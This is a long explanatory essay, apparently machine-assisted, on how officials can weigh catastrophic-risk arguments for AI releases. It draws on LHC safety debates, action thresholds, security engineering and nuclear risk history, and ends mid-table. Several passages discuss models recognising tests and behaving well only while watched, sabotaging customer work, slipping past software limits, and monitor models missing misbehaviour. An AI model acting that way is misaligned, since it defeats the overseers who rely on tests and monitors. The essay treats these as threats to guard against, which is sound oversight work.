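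Tegmark and Bostrom calculated a new limit of one in a trillion per year, based partly on how late in the universe's history the Earth formed. Kent replied, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, that the new argument contained a "fundamental error". He argued that if catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate after the planets form, that rate can't be inferred from the date of the Earth's formation. Physicists had now found fault with both the safety argument and its repair, although none of these criticisms showed that the collider was dangerous.

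### Whether the correction forbids everything

Ord and colleagues argue that the correction does not forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so will not destroy the world. They reason that, without any plausible way for a dropped pencil to cause a disaster, the world is just as likely to end because someone holds on to it, so the two tiny risks cancel out.

The reply does not remove the problem for AI, because experts have described ways AI could cause a catastrophe. But halting a model can also do unforeseen harm, for example by delaying a medical treatment. An official who doubts the argument that releasing a model is safe should have similar doubts about any argument that halting it is harmless.

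Ord and colleagues also apply the correction to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the 10% chance that they are right raises a reported risk of one in a billion a hundredfold, to about one in ten million.

Readers can never remove all doubt, but independent arguments reduce it. If two independent arguments for safety each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Physicists used this approach for the risk of black holes at the LHC, giving three arguments, each meant to hold if the ones before it failed. Kent warns that arguments that look independent may not be. The astronomical evidence about strangelets relied on theoretical assumptions, so an error in the theory could have undermined both the theoretical case for safety and the evidence meant to support it.

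The same concern applies to Anthropic's four arguments against severe hidden misalignment. Suppose each has a 20% chance of failing. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all four fail is 0.16%. But if there is a 5% chance that they share a flaw that defeats them all, such as the model recognising tests and behaving well during them, that chance rises to at least 5%, about thirty times higher. An official would learn more from one test that a model could not recognise than from a fifth argument with the same weakness.

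### The action threshold

The official needs to correct an estimate only if the correction could change her decision. That depends on the action threshold, the same ratio of cost to loss that separated funding research from halting a release in the earlier example:

p* = cost of the precaution / loss averted

For the halt it was 5%, and it would rise to 10% if the halt prevented only half of such catastrophes.

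Suppose an official's four advisers put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.5%, 2%, 8% and 30%. The official is considering four measures and assumes, for simplicity, that each would fully prevent a loss of 1,000 units.

| Measure | Cost | p* | Advisers whose estimates support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | 1 | 0.1% | All four |
| Outside tests before release | 10 | 1% | Three |
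| Six-month halt | 50 | 5% | Two |
| Permanent ban | 400 | 40% | None |

The highest estimate is sixty times the lowest, yet all four advisers support incident reports and none supports a ban. They split only on the outside tests and the halt, because p* for those measures falls between their estimates.

Even then, a wrong decision may do little harm. The expected loss from choosing wrongly is the distance between p and p* multiplied by the loss at stake. If the true probability is 4%, an official who halts the release wastes 10 units on average. If it is 30%, an official who allows the release loses 250. This also means that the highest estimates strongly influence an average. The four advisers' average of 10.1% supports a halt, but without the most worried adviser it falls to 3.5%, which is too low to support one. The official should therefore check the argument behind an estimate of 30%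 as carefully as the argument behind a reassuring one.

Economists have tried to estimate both sides of the ratio. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. At that value, a measure that cost $1,000 per person would have a p* of 0.01% if it removed the risk of everyone dying, and 1% if it removed only a hundredth of that risk. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he models, even without counting future generations. For comparison, he notes in a March 2025 draft that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

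### Big bang, low bar

The threshold for taking a risk seriously should fall as the potential loss grows. Price (2023) offers his title, *Big Bang, Low Bar*, as a slogan for this principle and hopes it will become as familiar as "correlation is not causation". He was responding to the editors of *Nature*, who had told people in an editorial to stop talking about an AI doomsday. In his view, they could not have had the expertise to dismiss the risk with as much certainty as its size required.

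Price draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that people are responsible for considering what will happen if they are wrong. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one can be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones. Both face uncertain evidence, but they set different standards of proof because their errors have different consequences. Douglas thinks scientists share this responsibility, so a scientist who calls something safe should consider who will be harmed if it is not.

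Price concludes that the burden of proof falls on those who want to set catastrophic risk aside, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want to restrict AI. They disagree less than it seems, because they are mostly considering different decisions. Price is asking whether a risk deserves serious attention, which takes little effort, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor are thinking of restrictions with large downsides, such as a ban on open models. The action threshold supports a low bar for attention and a higher one for bans.

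Price is less convincing when he suggests a safety standard. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he proposes this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. But airlines reached that rate through decades of repeated flights, and the figure leaves out the cost of making AI equally safe.

Kent used the size of the stakes to criticise the reassurances about RHIC. Dar and colleagues' limit on the risk of catastrophe came to two in 100 million over ten years of operation. With a world population of 6 billion, that allows up to 120 expected deaths, and Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He stressed that this was an upper limit and that the true risk may have been zero. But an official who has only the limit to go on should ask whether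 she would accept a risk that high.

Kent then compared the limit with British policy on radiation from nuclear waste. He argued that a consistent policy would require the risk of killing everyone to be well below one in 10^15 per year, or one in 10^22 if future generations count. No human argument is reliable enough to establish such figures on its own. Kent also answered the objection that such standards would stop many other activities. He said that policy would have to change if nobody could apply it consistently, but that critics should first identify the activities it would block.

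If p* keeps falling as the loss grows, anyone can justify any precaution by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over a wallet. The victim thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the mugger can always offer a larger reward.

Price accepts the objection in principle and says that people have to consider the expertise of whoever is raising the alarm. He adds that the objection does not apply to AI at present because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny. That is true of estimates for the whole technology, such as the expert panel's medians of 2% and 10%, but it may not be true of one company's next model. If an official estimates that model's risk at one in a million by multiplying two guesses, she has good reason to pay for another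 check of the safety argument. The estimate is a poor basis for halting the release, though, because the harm she would guess from a halt could be just as large.

### When the precaution is itself very costly

If a precaution would do nearly as much harm as the catastrophe, p* approaches 100%, and a low probability of catastrophe no longer justifies the precaution. Bostrom considers perhaps the precaution that gives up the most, never building superintelligence. He assumes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average without it and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, which exceeds 40 years as long as x is below about 97%. This 97% is p*, because never launching gives up 1,360 years per person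 and averts a loss of 1,400.

The answer depends on how much superintelligence would lengthen lives. If it added only 20 years, the threshold in Bostrom's model would be 33%. It depends even more on whose lives count, because Bostrom includes only people who already exist. Suppose that for each of them we also count 100,000 years of future people's lives, which extinction would prevent but which people could still live without superintelligence. The loss averted rises to 101,400 years, the cost stays at 1,360, and p* falls to 1.3%. (If superintelligence also improved those future lives, giving it up would cost more and p* would be higher.)

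In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, still objects to this restriction, since many people alive today care about future generations. He expects most people would reject the bargain outright if offered it, and he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

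In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley say that a prominent argument from the value of the long-term future implies that people today should reduce the risk of existential catastrophe even if this requires extreme sacrifices from them. They think democratic governments cannot base policy on that argument, but that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

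The threshold also depends on how much people value becoming richer. In another of his models, Jones finds that the wealth AI might bring could justify a one-in-three chance of extinction if people's welfare rises with the logarithm of their consumption. If further gains in consumption add much less to welfare than that, the acceptable risk falls sharply. Two officials who agreed on every fact about AI could therefore still disagree about the threshold.

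Most real proposals would only delay superintelligence, which sacrifices far less than giving it up forever. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of a world population of 8 billion. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, a year's delay would save more of the people now alive than would die because of it, provided it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. In Bostrom's model the best delay is usually less than ten years, and it is zero or very short when the initial risk is low. A delay helps only if someone uses the time to make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds that existing systems can still do harm during a pause and that a developer will have more computing power when it resumes.

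The asymmetry therefore still holds for precautions whose downsides are a small fraction of the loss, and a three-month outside test of Opus 5.5 would almost certainly qualify. It holds for a permanent ban only if people include enough of the future in the stakes or expect modest enough benefits from AI.

### Belief and Plausibility

The official needs a probability to use the action threshold. Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single probability hides how much of an expert's uncertainty is ignorance. He gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. How confident should you be of rolling a star?

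You have seen three of the six sides, one with a star and two blank. The star is evidence in favour, so that evidence is 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The two blank sides are evidence against, and removing them leaves 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. If someone asked you for a probability, you might assume that the hidden sides are like the ones you have seen and answer 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 exists because you haven't seen the other three sides, and it would close if you looked at them.

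Lohn suggests that experts divide 100% between their certainty that an AI catastrophe will happen (C), their certainty that it will not (N), and their ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and he calculates the probability as C / (C + N). He applies this to a study in which a sceptical group put the risk at 0.1% and a concerned group at 25%.

| Group | C (Belief) | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
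|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

With these figures, the two groups would agree on how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is, even though their probabilities differ 250-fold. They would disagree about how strong the evidence against it is, and how much remains unknown. Lohn made up the figures to show that such agreement is mathematically possible, but the reasons the groups gave suggest to him that their Beliefs differed too.

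He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. These questions take almost no effort to ask and could show policymakers whether two experts disagree about the evidence or about how to treat what nobody knows.

The numbers are less dependable. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If both assign it to certainty that no catastrophe will happen, their combined Belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses to combine them. Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming.

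Lohn's method also doesn't settle whether to compare Belief or Plausibility with p*. A danger that someone has just made up and nobody has investigated has a Belief of zero and a Plausibility of 100%, so an official who acted on Plausibility alone would be open to Pascal's mugging. If she acted on Belief alone, she would ignore every new danger until there was evidence of it, and by then it might be too late.

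When Belief and Plausibility both fall on the same side of p*, she doesn't have to choose between them. Suppose she treats the chance that a safety argument is flawed as ignorance. The report that put the risk at one in a billion, with a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, then has a Belief of about one in a billion and a Plausibility of about 0.1%. She can reject any measure with a p* of 5% without estimating the risk if the report is wrong. But if she thinks Anthropic's case for Opus 5.5 has a 10% chance of being flawed, Plausibility is at least 10%, which is above the 5% threshold for a halt. She then has to estimate the risk if the case is flawed, or pay for a test to reduce her doubt about it.

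## Trusted systems in security engineering

An official who doubts Anthropic's case for Opus 5.5 may be able to run only a few extra tests, so she needs to know which parts of the case most need testing. Security engineers, who build large computer systems to withstand attacks as well as accidents, have the same problem. Nobody can check every part of such a system, so they start with the parts whose failure could do the most damage.

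### Trusted and trustworthy

In *What Is Security Engineering?*, the first chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson (2020) follows the US National Security Agency (NSA) in defining a trusted component as one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component as one that won't fail. The security policy is a short statement of how the system protects things, for example that two managers must authorise any transaction over $1 million. Anderson imagines an NSA employee selling secret keys to a Chinese diplomat. The employee is trusted, because the agency's security depends on him, but he is not trustworthy.

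Each trusted part adds a way for the system to fail, so engineers try to have as few as possible. Risk analyses have trusted parts too. If a company's conclusion depends on one scientist's reading of the test results, that scientist is a trusted part, even if she is careless. A good reputation is evidence that she is trustworthy, but it doesn't make the conclusion depend on her any less.

### The trusted computing base

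In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (James Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's view that no available system was safe for this. The designers had planned only for accidents, so a user who wrote a malicious program could take control of the machine and read anything on it. The panel also thought that adding protection afterwards was unlikely to make such a system secure.

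Engineers design secure systems around a trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that enforces the security policy. A fault outside the base, such as one in a word processor, may ruin a document but can't reveal one user's secrets to another. Engineers keep the base small because faults are harder to rule out in a larger one.

The reference monitor, the core of the trusted computing base, allows or refuses each request to use a file or device. Every request must go through it, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely. Failing any one of these requirements defeats its purpose. For example, even a flawless monitor gives no protection against a program that can bypass it.

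An official can apply the same three requirements to a company's safety review. She can ask whether every release goes through it, including updates and models used only by staff, and whether people who want the release can change the reviewers' findings. She can also ask whether any reviewer has checked the whole argument, or whether it is too long to check.

### How much testing can show

Companies often test security by hiring people to attack a system. James Anderson's panel called these attackers "tiger teams", and AI companies call theirs "red teams". A successful attack proves that the system has a flaw. But the panel argued that if the team finds nothing, the system's security is unknown, because the result depends so much on the team's skill. The panel knew of no tiger team that had failed to break in.

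Ordinary testing also has limits, which *Assurance and Sustainability* (Ross Anderson, 2020), a later chapter of the textbook, describes mathematically. The chance that a single bug survives t random tests is e^(−Et), where E depends on the share of possible inputs that trigger it. This chance falls quickly as t rises. In a large system with many bugs, however, the chance that test number t fails is roughly k/t, where k is a constant, so the average time between failures is about t/k and grows only in proportion to the time spent testing. As a rule of thumb, showing that a system can run for a million hours between failures takes about a million hours of testing. A company that has tested a model for 10,000 hours therefore needs other evidence to claim that it will fail only once in a million hours. The tests also give little information about how the system will perform in different conditions.

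Attackers have a further advantage. Anderson supposes that a product has a million bugs and that each appears on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 10,000 hours finds about ten of them. A defender who tests for 100 million hours finds about 100,000, or a tenth of the total, so the chance that the defender has found all ten of the attacker's bugs is about one in ten billion. Real bugs often share a cause, which helps the defender because one repair can remove many of them.

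### Two signatures

Banks separate duties so that no single employee can complete a large transfer. Ross Anderson reports that banks fire about 1% of their branch staff each year, mostly for petty dishonesty. If one employee in 100 would steal and the bank paired employees at random, only one pair in 10,000 would consist of two thieves. The protection is much weaker if employees can choose their partners, or if the second signs whatever the first has signed.

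A company can apply the rule to AI by requiring two people to approve a release, each with the power to stop it. This makes the company less likely to release an unsafe model but more likely to reject a safe one. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of safe models, and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair will reject nearly 10% of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful a delay would be, so a company might require two approvals for a new model and only one for a small repair.

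### Thompson's compiler

Anything people use to check a system also becomes a trusted part. The best-known demonstration is in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a lecture by a co-creator of the Unix operating system. It concerns the compiler, the program that translates human-written source code into the binary code a machine runs.

Thompson first altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him into any account. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration, which made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. After compiling the altered source once, he could delete both alterations from it, and the binary compiler would go on inserting them into every later version. A reviewer could then read all the source code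 of the login program and the compiler without finding anything wrong.

Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not entirely create themselves. He could have hidden the alterations at a lower level, even in the hardware's built-in instructions, where they would have been harder still to detect. If a company uses one AI model to look for bad behaviour in another, the first model has the same role as the compiler, and someone who reviews only the behaviour it flags will not see what it missed.

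There are defences against hidden alterations in a compiler, although Thompson's conclusion, taken literally, would rule out using almost any computer. A note in an annotated copy of his lecture cites a doctoral dissertation that describes one. One approach uses a second compiler from an unrelated source. An engineer uses it to translate the suspect compiler's source code, then uses the result to translate the same source again. If the suspect compiler is clean, and translation always gives the same output for the same input, the final version should match the suspect compiler exactly. The second compiler can have many other faults, as long as it doesn't contain the same hidden alterations. A second AI model could check the first in a similar way, but two models trained on similar data may well miss the same things.

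### When the vendor pays for the evaluation

Most buyers can't carry out such checks and need someone else to do them. The NSA did this for US government computers from 1985 to 2000, using criteria known as the Orange Book. The grades ran from C1, for a system with basic access controls, to A1, which required a formal proof about the design. B3, the grade below A1, required a trusted computing base that was minimal and resistant to tampering. The government both paid for the evaluations and relied on them, so it had little reason to want an easy pass. But an evaluation could take two or three years, by which time the product was obsolete.

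European governments developed a scheme in which the vendor arranged the evaluation. The United States and its allies then agreed on a shared standard, the Common Criteria, under which vendors pay the laboratory. Ross Anderson writes that vendors under the European scheme began to shop around for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish soonest. Laboratories could in theory lose their licences for cutting corners, but none ever did. Under the Common Criteria, rigour varied between countries. German evaluations had a reputation for being almost impossibly difficult, while laboratories in Spain and Hungary were lenient. Some vendors also had laboratories evaluate the code that starts a device but leave out most of its operating system.

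If vendors can shop around for a laboratory that will pass their product, a certificate can be weak evidence of security even when every laboratory is honest. Suppose a laboratory always passes a secure product and passes an insecure one 20% of the time. A secure product is then five times as likely to pass as an insecure one. But if the vendor of an insecure product can try five laboratories whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. A secure product is now only 1.5 times as likely to be certified as an insecure one. Buyers could recover most of the lost information by insisting on seeing every result, including the failures.

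A certificate can also discourage buyers from making their own checks. Anderson describes a bank that uses a certified device and then faces a claim from a defrauded customer. The bank can argue that it followed industry standards, so the certificate protects the bank even if the device doesn't protect the customer. The vendor then needs to do only enough work to satisfy the evaluation laboratory.

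*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) reports that people regularly discover vulnerabilities in certified payment equipment, some of them easy to exploit. Ross Anderson co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent support for his textbook. These vulnerabilities also don't show that certification failed to help, since uncertified equipment might have had more.

One study he cites did compare the two groups, for a voluntary scheme that certified websites. Certified sites were more likely than others to try to load malicious software onto visitors' computers. Certification was cheap and easy to get, so it attracted weaker companies, while well-known brands didn't apply. The British intelligence agency GCHQ, which sponsored the Common Criteria in the UK, decided by 2017 that the criteria were neither necessary nor sufficient for security, and withdrew in 2019.

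Competition between evaluators doesn't always lower standards. Anderson cites a 2006 model by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, in which vendors usually seek approval from a single certifier and resist pressure to improve the product. One exception is a certifier that cares more about users than vendors do, such as a charity that certifies sustainable goods. Anderson's remedy is hostile review by people who gain from finding faults. NASA paid contractors a bonus for every bug they found in the software for crewed space flights, and IBM had two teams try to break each other's cryptography. An official who pays AI testers this way would need someone else to judge their findings, because the testers would have a motive to exaggerate.

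### What "safe to release" depends on

These rules also apply to analyses of AI models. Suppose a company wants to release a model that writes and runs code for businesses. Its report concludes that the model is safe to release because the model attempted no sabotage in 2,000 simulated jobs. The official finds the trusted parts of this analysis by looking for every person, dataset, tool and assumption whose failure would leave the conclusion unsupported.

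| Trusted part | How it could fail | How to remove or duplicate it |
|---|---|---|
| The test designer | Leaves out jobs where sabotage would be tempting | A second team writes its own jobs without seeing the first set |
| The 2,000 jobs | Differ from what customers will ask for | Add jobs from a small trial with real customers |
| The assumption that the model doesn't recognise tests | The model behaves well only while it is being watched | More tests of the same kind won't help |
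| The AI grader that reads the records | Misses sabotage | People read a random sample and plant known cases for it to find |
| The activity logs | Omit some of the model's actions | A separate machine keeps a second log |
| The assumption that the company will release the model it tested | Someone changes the model after the tests | Compare digital fingerprints of the two files |
| The assumption that customers will give the model no more access than the tests did | Customers connect it to critical systems | Software enforces the limit |
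| The head of safety, who alone signs the report | Wants to meet the release date | A second person, outside the product team, can refuse |

Some of the people a report's conclusion depends on are easy to overlook, such as the programmer who wrote the logging software. The conclusion doesn't depend on an eminent scientist who wrote the foreword, because her mistakes wouldn't change it.

Suppose each of the eight parts has an independent 3% chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.97^8, or about 22%. Comparing the files removes one part. If the company also duplicates five others, and each pair fails only when both members do, the chance falls to about 6%. If each pair also has a 1% chance of a shared fault, for example because its two teams trained together, the chance is about 11%. If a part fails, the tests no longer show that the model is safe, though the failure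 doesn't itself make the model dangerous.

Most of the remaining doubt comes from the assumptions about test recognition and customers' access. A software limit on what the model can reach could help with both. If the limit is strict enough to prevent a catastrophe even when the model misbehaves, it gives the company a second reason to call the release safe. If there is a 3% chance that the limit fails and an independent 10% chance that the tests mislead, the chance of both is only 0.3%. But the two failures may be related, since a model that can deceive its testers may also be able to get around the limit.

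An alarming analysis also has trusted parts. If a tester reports that the model tried to sabotage a job, the official should ask whether the log is genuine, whether the instructions invited the behaviour and whether it happens again. This list is shorter because one sound record is enough to show that the model sometimes attempts sabotage, while the claim that it never does depends on all the tests. A forecast that the model will cause a catastrophe depends on much more, including what the model could do outside the test and whether anyone would stop it.

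### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write out such dependencies in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby apply experience from these fields to AI. They specialize in critical systems and were among the first to propose structured safety cases, but describe themselves as outsiders to AI.

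In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, the engineers of an aircraft system describe its surroundings, state what it must do and look for hazards. They then write safety requirements and check that these deal with every hazard. Next they specify how the system will work and verify that the finished product meets the specification. Finally, they assemble the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the product. In every case, investigators have blamed requirements that did not deal with all the hazards.

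The Boeing 737 Max's flight-control software depended on a single sensor that measured the angle of the aircraft's nose to the airflow. According to Ross Anderson, birds and ground crews often damage these sensors, but Boeing's safety analysis did not anticipate that the software might activate when it shouldn't. Two crashes killed 346 people. The sensor was a trusted part that the engineers could have duplicated, and the repaired software reads two sensors.

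Bloomfield and Rushby recommend Assurance 2.0, a strict kind of safety case that they developed. It starts with the claim that a system is safe and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. At each step, the smaller claims must logically guarantee the larger one. The people who write the case must also be unable to think of any new information that would change their minds.

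The method separates what someone measured from the more useful claim they draw from it. In the example, the company found that the model attempted no sabotage in 2,000 jobs, and the useful claim is that it won't sabotage customers' work. To infer the claim from the measurement, the company needs a theory of why behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that AI evaluation lacks such theories and that current methods, including red-teaming, give "very low confidence".

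A safety case should state both how safe the system is and how confident its authors are in that judgement. They might be 95% confident that a failure will happen less than once in a billion hours. A cautious way to combine doubts about the parts of a case is to add them. For the eight parts above, this gives 24% instead of 22%, and the total is never too low, even if the failures are related.

Another method, the "chain of confidence", also asks how wrong the authors might be. Suppose they are 95% confident that the risk of catastrophe is below 0.01%. If they are wrong, they are 99% confident that it is below 1%, and if they are wrong about that too, they assume the catastrophe is certain. The risk is then at most

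0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 0.99 × 1% + 0.05 × 0.01 × 100% = 0.11%

or about eleven times the original limit. This is the correction that Ord and colleagues recommend, applied twice.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main dangers in writing a safety case. Their method has authors record doubts, called defeaters, against any part of the argument. Before finishing the case, they must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The defeaters stay in the record, so later reviewers can see whether someone has already considered their objections. Others can also write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe.

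Analysts must also ask whether their evidence would fit the opposite conclusion. If a safe model would certainly pass all 2,000 tests, but a dangerous one would recognise them and have an 80% chance of passing them all, a clean result is only 1.25 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. A company that asked only whether the result was consistent with safety would overlook how weak the evidence is.

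These rules make bias easier to see, but they don't remove it. A company that wants to release its model can raise weak doubts and refute them at length. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding independent and diverse opinions. The official could have a critic write the list of defeaters without the company's input, and then check that the company has answered each one.

### Software and expert judgement

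This works best when engineers can say exactly what a system must do. They can specify that a reference monitor must refuse any user without clearance, and they may be able to prove that a small enough monitor always will. Nobody can write a comparable specification for sound judgement about the chance of catastrophe. An expert may weigh the same evidence differently next month, and no proof could show that her judgement won't fail.

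AI models create a similar difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that people don't understand in detail how trained models work, and that they use the same model for many different purposes. A model's developer therefore can't fully specify either the model or the settings where it will be used. Often, neither the judgement in an AI risk analysis nor the system it assesses can be verified.

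Engineers have always relied on judgement. If Bloomfield and Rushby are right about aircraft accidents, verification already works well enough, and the failures come from people's decisions about what could go wrong. Separation of duties and hostile review make such decisions safer without requiring a specification. An official can ask for both in an AI risk analysis, along with a list of its trusted parts.

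An official who wants to keep the trusted part small should look for short arguments, but still want several of them. Removing a step from a chain of reasoning removes a way for it to fail, while removing an independent line of evidence weakens the conclusion. However, Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers can't simply assume that two separately developed components will fail independently, or easily measure how much the second one helps. The same problem arises with two experts who learned from the same sources.

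The percentages in the example are also harder to obtain for people than for machines. An engineer may have failure records for thousands of sensors, but nobody has comparable records for experts who judge catastrophic risk. The official can still use assumed figures to compare two ways of organising a review, though she shouldn't report the result as the probability that the review is wrong.

An official can sometimes avoid relying on predictions of a model's behaviour by asking for a different kind of argument. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the unfounded fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. An engineer could estimate how likely a meltdown is to arrange the fuel in the necessary way, but it is far more convincing to show that the core doesn't contain enough of the right material. Similarly, a company might argue that its model is unlikely to misuse access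 to a power grid. If it can show instead that the model has no connection to the grid, an outside engineer can check this, and the official no longer needs to rely on anyone's view of what the model would do with access.

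## Risk analyses in other fields, compared with what happened

Researchers in other fields have analysed rare disasters for longer than AI researchers have, and enough time has passed to compare some of their analyses with what happened. Official analyses reassured the public about nuclear reactors, the Space Shuttle and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and alarmed the public about swine flu in 1976.

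### The Rasmussen report on nuclear reactors

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a study of the damage a major reactor accident could do. The potential damage was alarmingly large, and the AEC had no credible estimate of how likely such an accident was. Bartel (2016) recounts this history in *WASH-1400*, written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory duties. Some experts refused to give a probability, because giving any number would imply that the probability could be known. In the 1960s a contractor gave estimates between one in 100 million and one in 10^16 per year. At the lowest estimate, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The AEC set the estimates aside and never published the updated study it had wanted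 them for.

In 1970 a senator asked to see the update. The AEC refused, but promised a new study and recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead it. Sixty people worked on it over three years, mostly at AEC headquarters, and it cost about $4 million. The NRC published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report.

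No commercial reactor of the kind Rasmussen studied had melted down, so his team had to build its estimate from smaller failures. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 100 reactor-years (one reactor running for 100 years, or 100 reactors for one) and each of two emergency pumps fails to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the core loses its cooling once in a million reactor-years. But if a single maintenance mistake also disables both pumps one time in 1,000, which engineers call a common-cause failure, the rate is eleven times higher.

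Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by 1980. They thought their probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. In the executive summary, they put the chance of an accident at one of the 100 reactors killing 1,000 people at one in a million per year, about the same as for a meteor. That comparison included only deaths soon after the accident, and they covered later deaths from cancer separately in the summary.

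### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

The NRC's press release called the report "a soundly based and impressive work". Critics disagreed, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, which published its own evaluation, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). After a congressman complained that the report gave a misleading impression of certainty, the NRC asked seven experts to review it. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group, which included past critics and past defenders of the report.

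Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether Rasmussen's core-melt figure was too high or too low. His team had handled common-cause failures badly, which tended to make the figure too low, but also hadn't accounted for operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which tended to make it too high. The reviewers were certain only that the error range was too narrow, and they couldn't say by how much. When an interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* asked Lewis whether the findings might be right with no way of measuring whether they were, he said that was exactly right.

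Lewis and colleagues also found the report "inscrutable", which had made its calculations hard for critics to follow. They thought its peer review had been inadequate and its executive summary described the contents poorly. They still considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, especially to compare different kinds of accidents.

One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, added in a footnote that he doubted the method could give high confidence in a probability well below the limit set by experience. If the yearly chance of a melt is r, the chance of none in N reactor-years is (1 − r)^N, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/N. By 1978 the largest American reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a melt, so experience could rule out a rate above roughly one in 100. Rasmussen's figure was 200 times lower, and confidence that the rate was that low had to come from the model.

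In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The commission no longer regarded the overall estimate of risk as reliable, although it supported wider use of the method.

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. After a pump failed, a relief valve opened and stuck open. The control panel indicated that it had closed, so the operators didn't realise that coolant was escaping, and they shut off pumps that the core needed. Little radiation reached the public.

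Rasmussen's team had not foreseen this exact sequence and had studied a different make of reactor. But they had found that small leaks and human errors mattered more than most engineers believed, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was neglecting this finding. The NRC now says in an online history that the accident rescued the study. The accident vindicated the team's ranking of dangers, but it was also evidence against their headline estimate of a one in 20,000 chance of a melt per reactor-year. At that rate, the chance of a melt within 300 reactor-years was only 1.5%, and even at the top of the team's error range it was about 7%.

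### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, had a longer record to work with. They compared typical predictions for individual plants with what happened over 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. They counted core damage at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, where three reactors melted after the 2011 tsunami. The table uses the highest rates in their range of predictions. The last column gives the chance of seeing at least the lower of the two observed counts at those rates, assuming that accidents are independent.

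| Event | Predicted rate per reactor-year | Expected number | Observed number | Chance if the prediction was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 1.5 | 3 to 5 | 8–19% |
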